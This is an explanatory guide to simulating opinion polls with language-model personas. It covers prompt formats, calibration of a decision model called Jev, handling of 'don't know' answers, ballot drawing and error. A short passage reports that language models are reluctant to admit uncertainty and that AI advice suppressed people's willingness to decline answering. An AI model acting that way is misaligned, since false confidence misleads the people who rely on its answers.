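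Price is Jev's clearest advantage. Willison gives it as $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At about 300 tokens per request, ten thousand personas would cost about 13 cents. Jev is also fast. In an example from Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), it answered a request with four questions about a customer's complaint in 0.45 seconds. Every reply comes in a form that a program can use directly.

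Whether the probabilities suit opinion polling is less certain. TypeSafe has not published how Jev works, but Hume (2026) sent it 10,000 requests and, in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, describes it as reading probabilities from the model's internal representations and training them against outcomes. An invented driver has no outcome to train on. The probabilities can be off even for tasks with right answers. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that answers Jev gave a probability of 0.6 to 0.7 were right only 44 percent of the time. Jev also gives no reasons, as Willison notes with some discomfort. When a simulated group gives strange results, the researcher can only change the persona and send it again.

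### Asking once for the whole population

A direct population query drops the personas:

> What percentage of adults in Wisconsin would answer Yes, No and Don't know to this question?

Doudkin used queries like this as a baseline. Over nine pairings of a model with one of the three main questions, the query had a mean absolute error of 6.27 points, compared with 12.39 for the same models' panels of ticked lists, and it was more accurate in all nine. Panels that gave probabilities had a lower mean error than the query, at 5.34 points once the German ones had been scaled to the permitted total, but the query was more accurate in five of the nine pairings. Each figure for the query is an average of up to 20 repetitions, and a single repetition did nearly as well, with an error of 6.45 points. So repeating a request removes very little of the error, most of which is a bias that every repetition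 shares.

One reason for the query's success may be that the models contain some information about the published survey results. When Doudkin forced two models to recall the named survey, their errors fell by 0.5 and 1.6 points. Doudkin also calculated unpublished figures for three narrow groups, such as men aged 18 to 29 in the South with no education beyond high school. For these groups, the query's error was 7.5 points and the better kind of panel's was 7.7, while repeating the national figures for every group gave an error of 7.0.

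Both methods do poorly here, which weakens the usual argument for personas, that they show how groups differ. Personas are still needed to produce individual ballots and to see what happens when the makeup of the population changes. But asking for the three probabilities costs almost nothing, and a researcher with a simulated topline should always do it. If the two figures differ by many points, the researcher shouldn't prefer the panel's figure just because it comes from thousands of ballots.

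### Option order, labels and wording

The model's probabilities may change with how the request presents the question. In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave language models questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey. According to Shor and colleagues' summary, the models favored whichever option was labeled "A". Shuffling the options removed this bias but left the answers close to random, whatever the model's size.

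Larger models have since become more consistent, but the degree depends on how the answer is obtained. Ahnert and colleagues asked every question in four forms, with the options in the original or reverse order and labelled with full words or letters. They measured how often the most probable option stayed the same, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For their largest models, single answers in a fixed format scored 0.74, stated distributions 0.60 and first-token probabilities 0.27.

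Token probabilities became least accurate when letters replaced the answer options. On the 2016 US vote, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, for matching individual voters when the options were the candidates' full names. The score was 0.44 with the names reversed and 0.17 with letters in their place. This suggests using the words Yes, No and Don't know as the options.

The order of the facts in the persona can also matter. Shor and colleagues compared models with participants in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study on 30 policy questions. Average topline errors ranged from 8 to 24 points across the models in their tables. For one model, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers shuffled the demographic and political facts about 200 people in 100 different ways. Support for a policy differed by 5.9 to 19.9 points between the lowest and highest runs, depending on the question.

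The range overstates how unstable the models' preferences are, because it grows with the number of runs. Shor and colleagues conclude that the preferences are not stable at all, but the typical deviation from a question's average was only about 2 points. Some of that deviation would probably appear without shuffling, since 200 single answers vary by chance. Repeating one fixed order 100 times would show how much of it is due to chance.

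Instructions that look harmless also affect the results. Doudkin instructed the personas to answer according to what is "typical and plausible" for someone like them. Removing this instruction reduced the advantage of probabilities over ticked lists from 4.8 to 3.3 points in one model, mainly because the probabilities got worse. Telling the model to imagine one person drawn at random improved the ticked lists, but the options that nobody had ticked still got no ticks.

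Averaging the probabilities from several versions of the question reduces the effect of answer order. For a yes/no question, one version lists Yes first and another lists No first, and both list Don't know last if the human panel saw it there. Suppose the driver's probabilities of yes, no and don't know are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 with Yes first, and 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12 with No first. The averages are 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11, and the 8-point gap on yes measures how much the order matters for him.

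Averaging the probabilities over two or three phrasings of the instructions can also reduce errors that differ between phrasings. The survey question should keep its exact wording. Averaging doesn't correct errors that all the phrasings share, so if the model overestimates support for a ban under every phrasing, the average will too.

The researcher also needs a rule for malformed replies. A program can check that each reply has three non-negative numbers that sum to 100. A total of 99 or 101 is probably due to rounding and can be rescaled. For anything further off, the program should ask the model again. Doudkin's program asked again up to twice, which left 99.5 percent of replies usable overall. But on the German question, 94 of 500 probability replies from Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash were still malformed. Dropping many replies can distort the simulated population, so the researcher should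 record which personas the dropped replies came from. If most of those personas belong to one group, the weights no longer match the target.

### A recommended request

For most polls the stated distribution is the best choice. It did better than single answers in the work of Gong and colleagues, on Doudkin's uncapped questions and on three of Ahnert and colleagues' four surveys. It also works with any model that can write. A request for the driver would read:

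> In October 2026 a polling organization asks adults in Wisconsin: "Should the state ban phones in public-school classrooms?" They can answer Yes, No or Don't know.
>
> Consider 100 adults who fit this description: man, 47, delivery driver, rural Wisconsin, high-school diploma, political independent, votes in most elections.
>
> How many of the 100 would give each answer? Reply with three whole numbers that sum to 100, labeled Yes, No and Don't know, and no explanation.

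The request is for how many of 100 people would give each answer, because the program that later draws the ballots treats each probability as a share of people. It leaves out a reminder that people differ, since the one Gong and colleagues tried didn't help. It also doesn't call for reasons, since their small benefit rarely justifies the extra cost.

Two orders and three phrasings make six versions, so running every version on 96 persona texts takes only 576 requests. With several thousand distinct texts, the researcher can instead give each persona one version at random. The topline still averages over all six versions, and the researcher can compare the six parts of the sample to see whether any version stands out. If the parts differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher should report the difference alongside the topline.

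A decision model is a reasonable alternative when there are very many personas or questions, if the researcher first compares it with a stated distribution on a few hundred personas and with real answers where they exist. Token probabilities suit researchers who run their own model and don't want it to write out the probabilities as numbers. These researchers should use full words as options, ask how the person would answer rather than which answer is most probable, and check how much probability falls outside the three options. The direct population query is enough for someone who needs only a topline.

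Single-answer prompts remain useful for simulated interviews, where the researcher asks a persona to explain its answer or responds with a new argument. Gong and colleagues mention this as the main advantage of such prompts over asking for a distribution. They offer little for a poll with one question.

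## What the probabilities mean and how to treat don't know

Suppose the model returns 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no, ignoring don't know for now. This could mean that of 100 people who fit the persona, 60 want a phone ban and say so whenever a pollster calls, and 40 never do. It could also mean that all 100 waver, and each says yes on six days out of ten. Or the 0.6 could reflect uncertainty about the group, because the model's training text might fit a group in which 90 percent want a ban just as well as one in which 30 percent do, and 0.6 is the average of the two.

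The drawn ballots look the same in every case:

| What is true of the 100 people | Yes answers in a survey of all 100 | Yes ballots in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The group is split 60 to 40 | 60 | 60, give or take 5 |
| Every member wavers | 60, give or take 5 | 60, give or take 5 |
| The share is 90 or 30 percent, and the model can't settle which | 90 or 30 | 60, give or take 5 |

Suppose the model gives yes a probability of 0.6. This could mean that 60 percent of the group would say yes, or that each member is wavering and has a 0.6 chance of saying yes. The poll's expected overall result is the same in both cases, because a person picked at random has a 0.6 chance of saying yes. But the model might instead be unsure whether the true share is 30 or 90 percent. The simulated poll would then show about 60 percent and miss the true share by about 30 points, and the ballots wouldn't reveal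 whether the result was too high or too low. Drawing 10,000 ballots instead of 100 would cut the standard error from about 5 points to half a point, but it wouldn't reduce the 30-point error.

Some of that error can cancel across groups. If the model were wrong by 30 points about each of 36 equally large groups, too high for some and too low for others at random, the topline would typically be off by 5 points (30 divided by the square root of 36). But a model's errors about a policy are seldom independent across groups. If the training text leaves open how popular phone bans are in general, the figures for the delivery driver and a retired teacher will be too high or too low together, and the topline will be off by nearly 30 points. Large disagreements between models or phrasings are a warning of this shared error. Agreement is weaker evidence against it, since most models are trained on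 much the same text.

### Wavering people and predictable personas

To explain why people waver, the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that a survey answer is an average of whatever considerations come to mind at the moment. On this view, a person's answer is something like a ballot drawn at random from a set of probabilities. Say the driver has ten thoughts about phones in classrooms, six of which favor a ban. If a single thought comes to mind, he says yes six times in ten. If he weighs three at once and goes with the majority, the chance of a yes rises to two in three. A news story about a school emergency, or the previous question in the survey, can change which thoughts come first.

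A pollster can tell a split group from a wavering one only by asking the same people twice. Everyone in the split group gives the same answer again, but only about 52 of the 100 people in the wavering group do (0.6² + 0.4²), even though about 60 say yes each time.

Suchecki and Florès used their personas of real Europeans to test whether synthetic respondents behave like people drawn from a varied group. The persona accounted for 19 percent of the variation in people's answers. As a share of that same human variation, the variation tied to the persona was 62 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They call this stronger dependence on the persona over-determination.

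Suppose a population of two equal groups splits evenly on a yes/no question. If group membership explains 19 percent of the variation, about 72 percent of one group and 28 percent of the other say yes. At Gemini's 62 percent, the shares are about 89 and 11 percent. The topline is 50 percent in both cases, so checking only the topline would miss the difference.

Sending the same request again restored little of the missing variety. Differences between runs of the same persona came to only 12 percent of the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained. This gap persisted even when Suchecki and Florès assumed a human reliability as low as 0.5, on a scale where 1 means answers free of noise, though careless clicking by real people could account for part of it.

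The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, while the real participants' own answers correlated with that average at only 0.44. The models' correlation with the answer of the particular person behind the persona was lower, at 0.28 and 0.26. A model's single answer is therefore best understood as an estimate of what is typical for a profile. That is another reason to ask the model directly for the distribution of answers in a group, instead of hoping that repeated answers will vary the way people's answers do.

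### Calibration, and why it depends on who is asked

A researcher who wants to treat 0.6 as a share of people needs the model to be calibrated. A model is calibrated for yes answers if, for every probability p,

P(the person says yes, given that the model returned p) = p.

To check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, the researcher collects real survey answers, has the model give a probability of yes for each, and groups the answers by that probability. Of 1,000 answers with a predicted probability of about 0.6, about 600 should be yes. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of yes answers in each group, weighted by the number of answers in the group.

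A perfectly calibrated model can still get every topline wrong. Suppose a model returns 0.6 for everyone on each of 50 policy questions, and the true share of yes answers is 90 percent on half of them and 30 percent on the other half. Across all the questions, 60 percent of the answers are yes, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but each of the 50 toplines is wrong by 30 points. A researcher checking a model for polling therefore needs to compare predicted and true shares on each question, as well as checking calibration on the pooled answers.

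A model that gave every group the national average would also be calibrated, but it wouldn't show how groups differ. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the survey's overall average was still more accurate for particular groups than the models' answers. This is a hard baseline to beat, because nobody polling on a new question has that average yet. But the models' errors were also larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

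The models don't always err in the same direction. Pew reports from its own test that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Ratto found that models exaggerated differences on some topics and compressed them on others. So a researcher can't correct the probabilities by moving every group a fixed fraction of the way toward the average.

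Calibration also depends on both the model and the population. Suppose a model gives every adult a 0.6 probability of saying yes, when the true probability is 0.8 for the young and 0.4 for the old. In a state with equal numbers of each, 60 percent say yes and the model is calibrated. In a state where three quarters of adults are old, 50 percent say yes, so the same model's estimate is 10 points too high.

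Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, makes a general objection to TypeSafe's claim that its decision model, Jev, gives calibrated probabilities. Two companies may define spam identically but receive very different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message, so it can be right on average for one company and wrong for the other. Molas recommends treating Jev's numbers as scores that rank cases well, and converting them to probabilities with a few hundred labeled examples of one's own.

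The argument is sound for a model that sees only the message. It is weaker in polling, where the researcher can include the place, date and population in the request, and a model with enough knowledge could return different figures for Wisconsin's adults and Wisconsin's voters. Part of the objection is still serious, because good calibration on TypeSafe's data is no evidence of good calibration on a new opinion question.

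### Testing Jev where the right probability is known

Molas also points to a more basic failure. Users posted examples in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads. Differences between populations can't explain this error, because the request contained the correct probability.

Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested such cases with Sys1Cal-v1, a dataset of 92 problems in 365 versions. The text of each version fixes the probability. One problem has 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs", and the statement is that an object picked at random is a zor, so the right answer is 0.8. Harder problems need Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Some versions present the same numbers as a table or in prose, or add irrelevant details.

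Porcedda sent every version to Jev ten times in each of three formats and averaged the results. Noul, the format for yes/no statements, was off by 8 percentage points on average. Score, here a ten-step scale from "completely false" to "completely true", was off by 11. Choice, with the options True and False, was off by 24. Choice was also the least stable of the three. Its probabilities moved by 10 points on average between versions of the same problem, compared with 4 for Noul. SemIf, an open model that Porcedda tested in the Choice format, was off by 37 points on average.

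This is awkward for pollsters, because a question with three answers seems to need the Choice format. The errors are also lopsided, with Jev tending to return very high probabilities for True whenever the correct probability was one half or more.

Porcedda attributes the distortion to Jev's third value, "uncertain", which Choice leaves out before rescaling the other two to sum to 1. In the paper's example, the underlying values are 0.400 for true, 0.233 for false and 0.367 for uncertain. Dropping the last one gives 0.400 / (0.400 + 0.233), or 0.632, so the statement looks probably true to a user even though its corrected probability is 0.400. Reversing the distortion with a fitted curve cut the average error from 24 points to 12.

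The correction is useful, but the explanation is less certain than the paper's title suggests. As Porcedda acknowledges, a curve that fits well doesn't prove that Jev has a hidden third value. It is also strange that the curve takes the whole uncertain share from the false side. The problems are artificial too, since they test whether the model can correctly read a stated proportion, such as 800 out of 1,000. That is a minimum requirement for simulating a survey, where the model has to estimate from everything it has learned how many delivery drivers want phones kept out of classrooms.

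Jev does better on other benchmarks. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 4.5 percent for version 1.14 across tests of perception, reading and reasoning, the lowest of the models compared. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because expected calibration error in its usual form checks only the option a model ranks highest, while Porcedda checked the whole distribution, which a poll uses. An average over many datasets can also hide a large error on one of them.

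*TypedBench* (2026) cites independent tests with much worse results, including a 33-point swing in accuracy after a change of wording and a calibration error about four times what chance alone would produce. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran Jev on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* and found that its yes/no probabilities needed a separately tuned cutoff. On a set of unfair contract terms, tuning the cutoff raised micro-F1, an accuracy score, from 0.50 to 0.75. That is only weak evidence of miscalibration, because the best cutoff for micro-F1 is often not 0.5 even when the probabilities are perfect. These tests all have right answers and opinion polls don't, so they don't settle how good Jev's probabilities are for survey questions.

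### What people mean by don't know

So far the example has had two answers. A third, don't know, raises its own problems of interpretation, partly because people choose it for different reasons. Some have never thought about phones in classrooms, some see both sides and can't decide, and some don't know what the ban would cover. Others have a firm view but would rather not share it with a stranger.

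Published figures often mix these groups. According to the questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the data combine "don't know" over the phone, refusal over the phone and a skipped question online into one category. When a question offers "Not sure" as an option, this "No answer" category contains only skips and refusals, according to the notes to a later Pew survey on memories of September 11 (Pew Research Center, 2026). A researcher who compares simulated don't-knows with Pew's "No answer" figures may therefore be comparing indecision with refusals and skipped questions.

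The share of don't knows also depends heavily on whether the question offers that option. In experiments published in 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that offering it often raised the share by 20 points or more. Without the option, people who lack a view will usually pick an answer. They can do so easily because, in Zaller and Feldman's theory, one passing thought is enough to produce a yes.

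How many people answer "don't know" also depends on the subject. In Pew's survey, 83 percent of those old enough to be asked remembered exactly where they were when they heard about the attacks, 16 percent did not, and almost everyone answered. By contrast, when Verasight's *2026 Predictions* (2026) asked 2,000 people who would win the Grammy for album of the year, 37 percent chose "Not sure", more than twice the share of any nominee. Pew often includes "Not sure" in its questions about AI because AI is not at the front of most people's minds, its researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours.

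The percentage of the public that would choose don't know depends on the question format, so there is no single true value. If the human panel's list of answers didn't include don't know, the model's list shouldn't either.

### A respondent's ignorance and a model's uncertainty

A language model's training text probably contains thousands of articles about Grammy nominees and zoning rules, but a driver answering the survey may have read none of them. To simulate him well, the model has to return a high probability of don't know, even though its training text covers the subject in detail. The people of a small town, on the other hand, may all have strong opinions about a new bypass that the training text never mentions. If the model returned 0.7 for don't know because it had no information about the town, the simulated poll would wrongly show that most residents were undecided.

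Doubt about whether a statement is true and the share of people who have no opinion on it can both be written as percentages, so they are easy to confuse. Porcedda's "uncertain" value of 0.367, for example, measures doubt about whether the statement is true. It does not mean that 37 people in 100 have no opinion on it.

Single-answer prompts tend to produce too few don't-knows. In Verasight's first test, which gave models and people the same options, even the best model almost never answered don't know on political questions, while about 3 percent of people did. That gap is small, but the simulated answers to a question about zoning also included almost no don't-knows. Part of the cause may be that developers train models to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes language models as notoriously reluctant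 to admit uncertainty.

Their own experiments had 3,132 people answer difficult questions, with the option to decline any of them. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated declining to answer, even though the advice was wrong by design. These questions had right answers, so the result may not carry over to opinions. But if some members of an online panel consult a chatbot while they answer, the don't-know share in the human benchmark could fall too.

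Using probabilities carries the opposite risk of overstating don't know. Doudkin's panels gave rare options too much support, so a stated distribution may put 8 percent on don't know where 1 percent of people would choose it. The option's position can add to this, since don't know usually comes last. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report in *QSTN* that all nine models in their earlier tests favored whichever answer came last. Moving an answer from first to last place made one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, choose it more than 20 times as often. Swapping yes and no, as in the six-version request described earlier, doesn't reveal this effect, so it is worth running one extra version with don't know first to see how far its share moves.

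Kreutner and colleagues also removed the don't-know or refusal option and counted how many answers stayed the same. The share ranged from 11 percent in the two smallest Llama models to 81 percent in Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral 7B, with 73 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 76 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Reversing the order of the options changed more answers in every model. These models are old, and the count doesn't show whether the changed answers moved the way undecided people would. Still, removing a fallback option changed more than a quarter of Llama 3.3's answers. Before asking a two-option question and adding a don't-know share afterwards, a researcher should therefore check that the balance of yes and no is the same with and without the don't-know option.

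### How lost don't-knows create a majority

Suppose a state really divides as in the top row of this invented poll, and a simulation loses nearly all the don't-knows.

| | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People offered all three answers | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Simulated ballots | 52% | 46% | 2% |

The simulation gets the balance of opinion right, since about 53 percent of those who take a side say yes in both rows. But a newspaper would report the simulated result as majority support for the ban, even though 60 percent of the public has not endorsed it. With this balance, yes gets a majority whenever the don't-know share is below about 6 percent.

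The simulation also assumes that undecided people would lean the same way as everyone else, which may be wrong. If the 25 percent who don't know had to choose and split 10 for the ban and 15 against, the result would be a tie at 50. The people who say don't know are the ones a campaign would try to persuade, and the simulated poll leaves them out.

A human panel that saw only yes and no might give 52, 46 and 2, with 2 percent skipping the question. It is a mistake to present that result as the answer to a question that offered don't know as a third option, or to compare it with the results of such a question.

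### Asking in two steps

The remedy is to estimate separately whether a person would take a side and which side it would be. For the driver, the first request is:

> In October 2026 a poll asks adults in Wisconsin, "Should the state ban phones in public-school classrooms?" It offers Yes, No and Don't know. Out of 100 such adults, how many would choose Yes or No, and how many would choose Don't know?

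The other request keeps the same description and question:

> Consider only people of this description who would choose Yes or No. Out of 100 of them, how many would choose Yes?

Suppose the replies give a 0.8 chance of holding an opinion and a 0.6 chance of yes among those who hold one. Then

- yes = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- no = 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- don't know = 1 − 0.8 = 0.20

The three always sum to 1, and the program can draw a ballot from them as before.

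The main benefit is that the researcher can correct one part without changing the other. Suppose 30 percent of people are usually undecided in polls on similarly unfamiliar school policies with the same three options. Replacing 0.8 with 0.7 gives 0.42 for yes, 0.28 for no and 0.30 for don't know, and the balance between yes and no stays at 60 to 40. With a one-step request, a researcher who changes don't know must also decide how to change yes and no.

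For each persona, the researcher should multiply the probability of having an opinion by the probability of saying yes given an opinion, then average the results across personas. For example, a sample might contain two groups of equal size. In the first, 60 percent hold an opinion and 70 percent of those say yes. In the second, 90 percent hold an opinion and half of those say yes. The correct overall result is 43.5 percent yes, 31.5 percent no and 25 percent don't know, so 58 percent of opinion holders say yes. Averaging the 70 and 50 percent first would give 60 percent, because it weights the groups equally even though the first has fewer opinion holders.

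Two steps also suit Jev because each is a single statement for Noul, the format with the smallest error in Porcedda's test. The statements would be "This person would choose Yes or No rather than Don't know" and "If this person chose Yes or No, it would be Yes". Multiplying the results keeps the probabilities from summing to more than 1, as separate Noul answers can. However, Porcedda's test covered coins and counts rather than opinions, so Noul may not be the most accurate format for voters.

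The first request is the weak point, because splitting the question doesn't improve the model's estimate of how many people have thought about it. The researcher can test this estimate by sending the same request for a question on which almost everybody has a view, such as whether the president is doing a good job, and for one on which few people do, such as a minor zoning rule. If the don't-know shares hardly differ, the model's figure for phones in classrooms is of little use, and the researcher should take the share from human polls or publish only the split among people with an opinion, labeled that way.

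## Drawing the ballots and counting them

Each persona now has three answer probabilities. Turning them into a poll takes a few lines of code and no further requests to the model:

1. Divide the three numbers by their total, so that they sum to 1. A reply of 62, 27 and 12 sums to 101 and becomes 0.614, 0.267 and 0.119.
2. Choose a seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and write it down. The same seed and software will produce the same random numbers again.
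3. For each persona, generate a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. Record yes if the number is below the probability of yes, no if it is below the probabilities of yes and no added together, and don't know otherwise.
5. Multiply each ballot by the persona's weight if it has one, add up the ballots for each answer, and divide by the total weight.

Suppose 1,000 equally weighted personas get the question about phones in classrooms, and the model returns one of three sets of probabilities for each:

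| Personas | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 350 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

For one of the 250 personas in the bottom row, the boundaries are 0.45 and 0.80, so a random number of 0.83 makes the ballot a don't know. The expected number of yes ballots is 400 × 0.70 + 350 × 0.30 + 250 × 0.45, or 497.5. The corresponding sums are 377.5 for no and 125 for don't know.

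The most common programming mistake is to restart the generator with the same seed for every persona, which gives all 1,000 the same random number. If that number is 0.40, the 650 personas with a higher probability of yes all vote yes. If it is 0.20, all 1,000 do. The mistake is easy to spot because personas with identical probabilities all vote the same way, whereas 400 personas at 0.70 should produce about 280 yeses. Saving each random number next to its persona also helps, because if someone sorts the file differently before a rerun, the same seed pairs the numbers with different personas and the result changes.

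### Why the computer should make the draw

Language models are very bad at picking answers in proportion to their own probabilities, though this would be a simpler way to draw the ballots. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they requested a random whole number from 1 to 100, 78 percent of the replies were 42. When they ruled out 42, about half were 37. Having the model work through the drawing procedure in writing doesn't help, because the number it writes down as random isn't. Raising the temperature doesn't help either, because some of the targets would have needed a setting of about 17 and the maximum is 2.

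Personas had the same problem. On questions from Pew surveys, 57 percent of the persona-question pairs that Jang and colleagues repeated got the same answer in all 50 calls. With 100 personas answering each question once, 46 percent of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real ones. Asking the model once for the whole population's distribution, without personas, cut that to 22 percent.

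Jang and colleagues suggest varying the option order, the phrasing and the position of the persona text from call to call when a simulation needs the model to answer as the persona, as in conversations between invented people. This reduced the error from 46 to 36 percent. A poll doesn't need this partial fix, because the researcher can have the model state a distribution for each persona and then have a computer draw the answer from it.

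A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the US pollsters' professional body, is more optimistic about the models. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) write that within a year models went from always giving a group's typical answer to sampling from the group's distribution of answers. GPT-4o's tendency to choose 42 is a good reason not to rely on that. Researchers who do rely on it can easily test it by sending one persona's request 50 times and counting the different replies.

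### Three ways to count

Drawing is only one way to turn the probabilities into a topline. The researcher can also average them, or give each persona its likeliest answer. For the 1,000 personas above, the results are:

| Way of counting | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing one ballot per persona | 498, give or take 15 | 378, give or take 14 | 125, give or take 10 |
| Averaging the probabilities | 497.5 | 377.5 | 125 |
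| Taking the likeliest answer | 650 | 350 | 0 |

Drawing ballots at random and averaging the probabilities give the same result, apart from chance. Counting each persona's most likely answer instead turns a 12-point lead for yes into a 30-point lead and leaves no one undecided, rather than 125 people. This method is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If the model had given the 250 personas in the bottom row 0.39 for yes and 0.41 for no, yes would still lead by 9 points in the average, but no would lead by 20 in the count of most likely answers.

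Researchers sometimes count the most likely answers without intending to. At a temperature of zero, a model always writes its most probable token, so a single-answer prompt gives the persona's most likely answer. A majority vote over repeated replies has nearly the same effect. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) uses one to simulate choices between Democrats and Republicans, querying the model several times about each voter and recording the more frequent party as the vote. Adding queries moves the simulated electorate further from the probabilities. Even if the replies varied in line with those probabilities, a voter with a 0.7 chance of choosing the Democrat would get a Democratic vote 84 percent of the time with five replies and 98 percent of the time with 25.

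Majority voting works well on problems with a right answer, such as arithmetic, because it removes stray mistakes. It is also better than drawing a ballot for guessing how a particular person will answer. If the probabilities in the example were exactly right, the most likely answer would match the person's answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a drawn ballot. A vendor who tests a product by its accuracy on individuals will therefore prefer the most likely answers, and may then publish a topline that is 15 points too high.

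### When to draw and when to average

If the researcher only wants the topline, drawing ballots just adds noise. The same is true of breakdowns by anything written in the persona, such as age or region, because the researcher can average the probabilities within each group. Lee and colleagues averaged the stated distributions of 30 personas per demographic group without drawing any ballots. They used 30 because a pilot study showed little improvement beyond that number.

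The noise is largest in small groups. Among the 250 personas with a 0.45 probability of yes, the drawn share of yes typically differs from 45 percent by about 3 points. Among 20 such personas it typically differs by about 11 points, which a reader could easily mistake for a real difference between groups.

Drawing is necessary when each synthetic respondent must have one definite answer. This happens when only those who said yes get a follow-up question, or when the next program expects a file with one row per person. Cross-tabulating one answer against another also requires drawing, although separate draws for two questions treat the answers as independent once the persona is fixed. According to *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), answer shares that a model outputs directly are a prediction about a group, and they become individual records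 only once the researcher has chosen a rule for sampling from them.

A researcher who needs records can still avoid most of the noise. Drawing ten ballots per persona and giving each a weight of one tenth cuts the noise to about a third. Where many personas share the same probabilities, the researcher can instead assign answers in exact proportion to those probabilities. The 400 personas at the top of the table would then get 280 yeses, 80 noes and 40 don't knows, and the researcher would use random numbers only to choose which persona gets which answer.

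When comparing two versions of a poll, giving each persona the same random number in both makes the measured difference more accurate. Suppose a new wording raises every persona's probability of yes by 3 points. If each poll uses its own random numbers, the measured difference is typically off by about 2 points, which nearly hides the effect. Reusing the numbers means a ballot changes only when its number falls in the 3-point gap between the old and new probabilities, so the typical error drops to half a point.

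Redrawing the ballots with new random numbers also poorly simulates questioning the same people twice. In the example, only 47 percent of the personas would get the same ballot from two different seeds. *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, the paper that gave personas lasting quirks, recommends reporting how consistently synthetic respondents answer when asked again and how closely the correlations in their answers match those of real people.

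### How far chance moves the count

The "give or take 15" in the table follows from the probabilities alone. If a persona says yes with probability p, its ballot has a variance of p(1 − p), just as one random person's answer does in a survey. Each persona has its own random number, so the draws are independent and their variances add up:

standard deviation of the yes count = √( sum of p(1 − p) over all personas )

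The sum is 400 × 0.21 + 350 × 0.21 + 250 × 0.2475, or 219.4. Its square root, 14.8, is the standard deviation of the count, about 15 ballots in 1,000 or 1.5 percentage points. If the personas have unequal weights, the researcher multiplies each term by the square of the persona's weight, then divides the square root of the sum by the total weight to get the standard deviation of the share.

The choice of seed can change whether the simulated ballots show a majority for the ban. The expected yes share is just under half, but about 42 percent of seeds put it above half. A researcher who wanted a majority and tried five seeds would have a 93 percent chance of getting at least one. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the seed before seeing any results, or by publishing the expected share, which doesn't depend on a seed.

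The 1.5 points assume that the same 1,000 personas take part every time. If the researcher selected them at random from a larger file, another selection would have a slightly different mix. Hou and Wang give the variance of the result when there are K personas with r ballots each:

variance = (A + B/r) / K

A is the variance of the probabilities across personas, and B is the average of p(1 − p). In the example, A is 0.031 and B is 0.219, so one ballot per persona gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Averaging the probabilities is the same as letting r grow without limit. It lowers the standard deviation to 0.55 points, which only more personas can reduce further.

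### Why this is not a margin of error

Multiplying 1.5 points by 1.96 gives a figure that resembles a pollster's margin of error, but it leaves out any error in the model's average. The spread would be zero if the model wrongly gave every persona a probability of 1 for yes. Counting each persona's most likely answer also gives zero spread, even though the resulting topline in the example is 15 points away from the average.

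The full error has two parts. If the model's average differs from the true share by a bias b, then

average squared error = (drawing noise)² + b²

More ballots shrink only the noise. Suppose that 43.75 percent of the public would say yes, so the model's 49.75 percent is 6 points too high. If the researcher keeps the same mix of personas, the errors in percentage points are:

| Ballots | Drawing noise | Bias | Typical total error | Margin from the usual formula |
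|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 6 | 6.2 | ±3.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 6 | 6.0 | ±0.3 |

Drawing 100,000 ballots instead of 1,000 reduces the total error by about 0.2 points but the stated margin of error by 2.8 points. The published range would include the true share for about one random seed in 40 with 1,000 ballots and almost never with 100,000.

Hou and Wang calculated the same effect exactly for a smaller bias, where the true share is 45 percent and the model gives 50. A range that should contain the true share 95 percent of the time contains it 81.4 percent of the time with 100 ballots and 10.9 percent of the time with 1,000. The poll of 100 does better only because its range is wide enough to cover the bias.

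In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 give answer probabilities for synthetic respondents on 16 questions and compared the totals with Verasight's surveys of people. Going from 500 to 5,000 synthetic respondents reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Telling the model to reason step by step about each persona had cut the error by more, from roughly 8.0 to 6.7.

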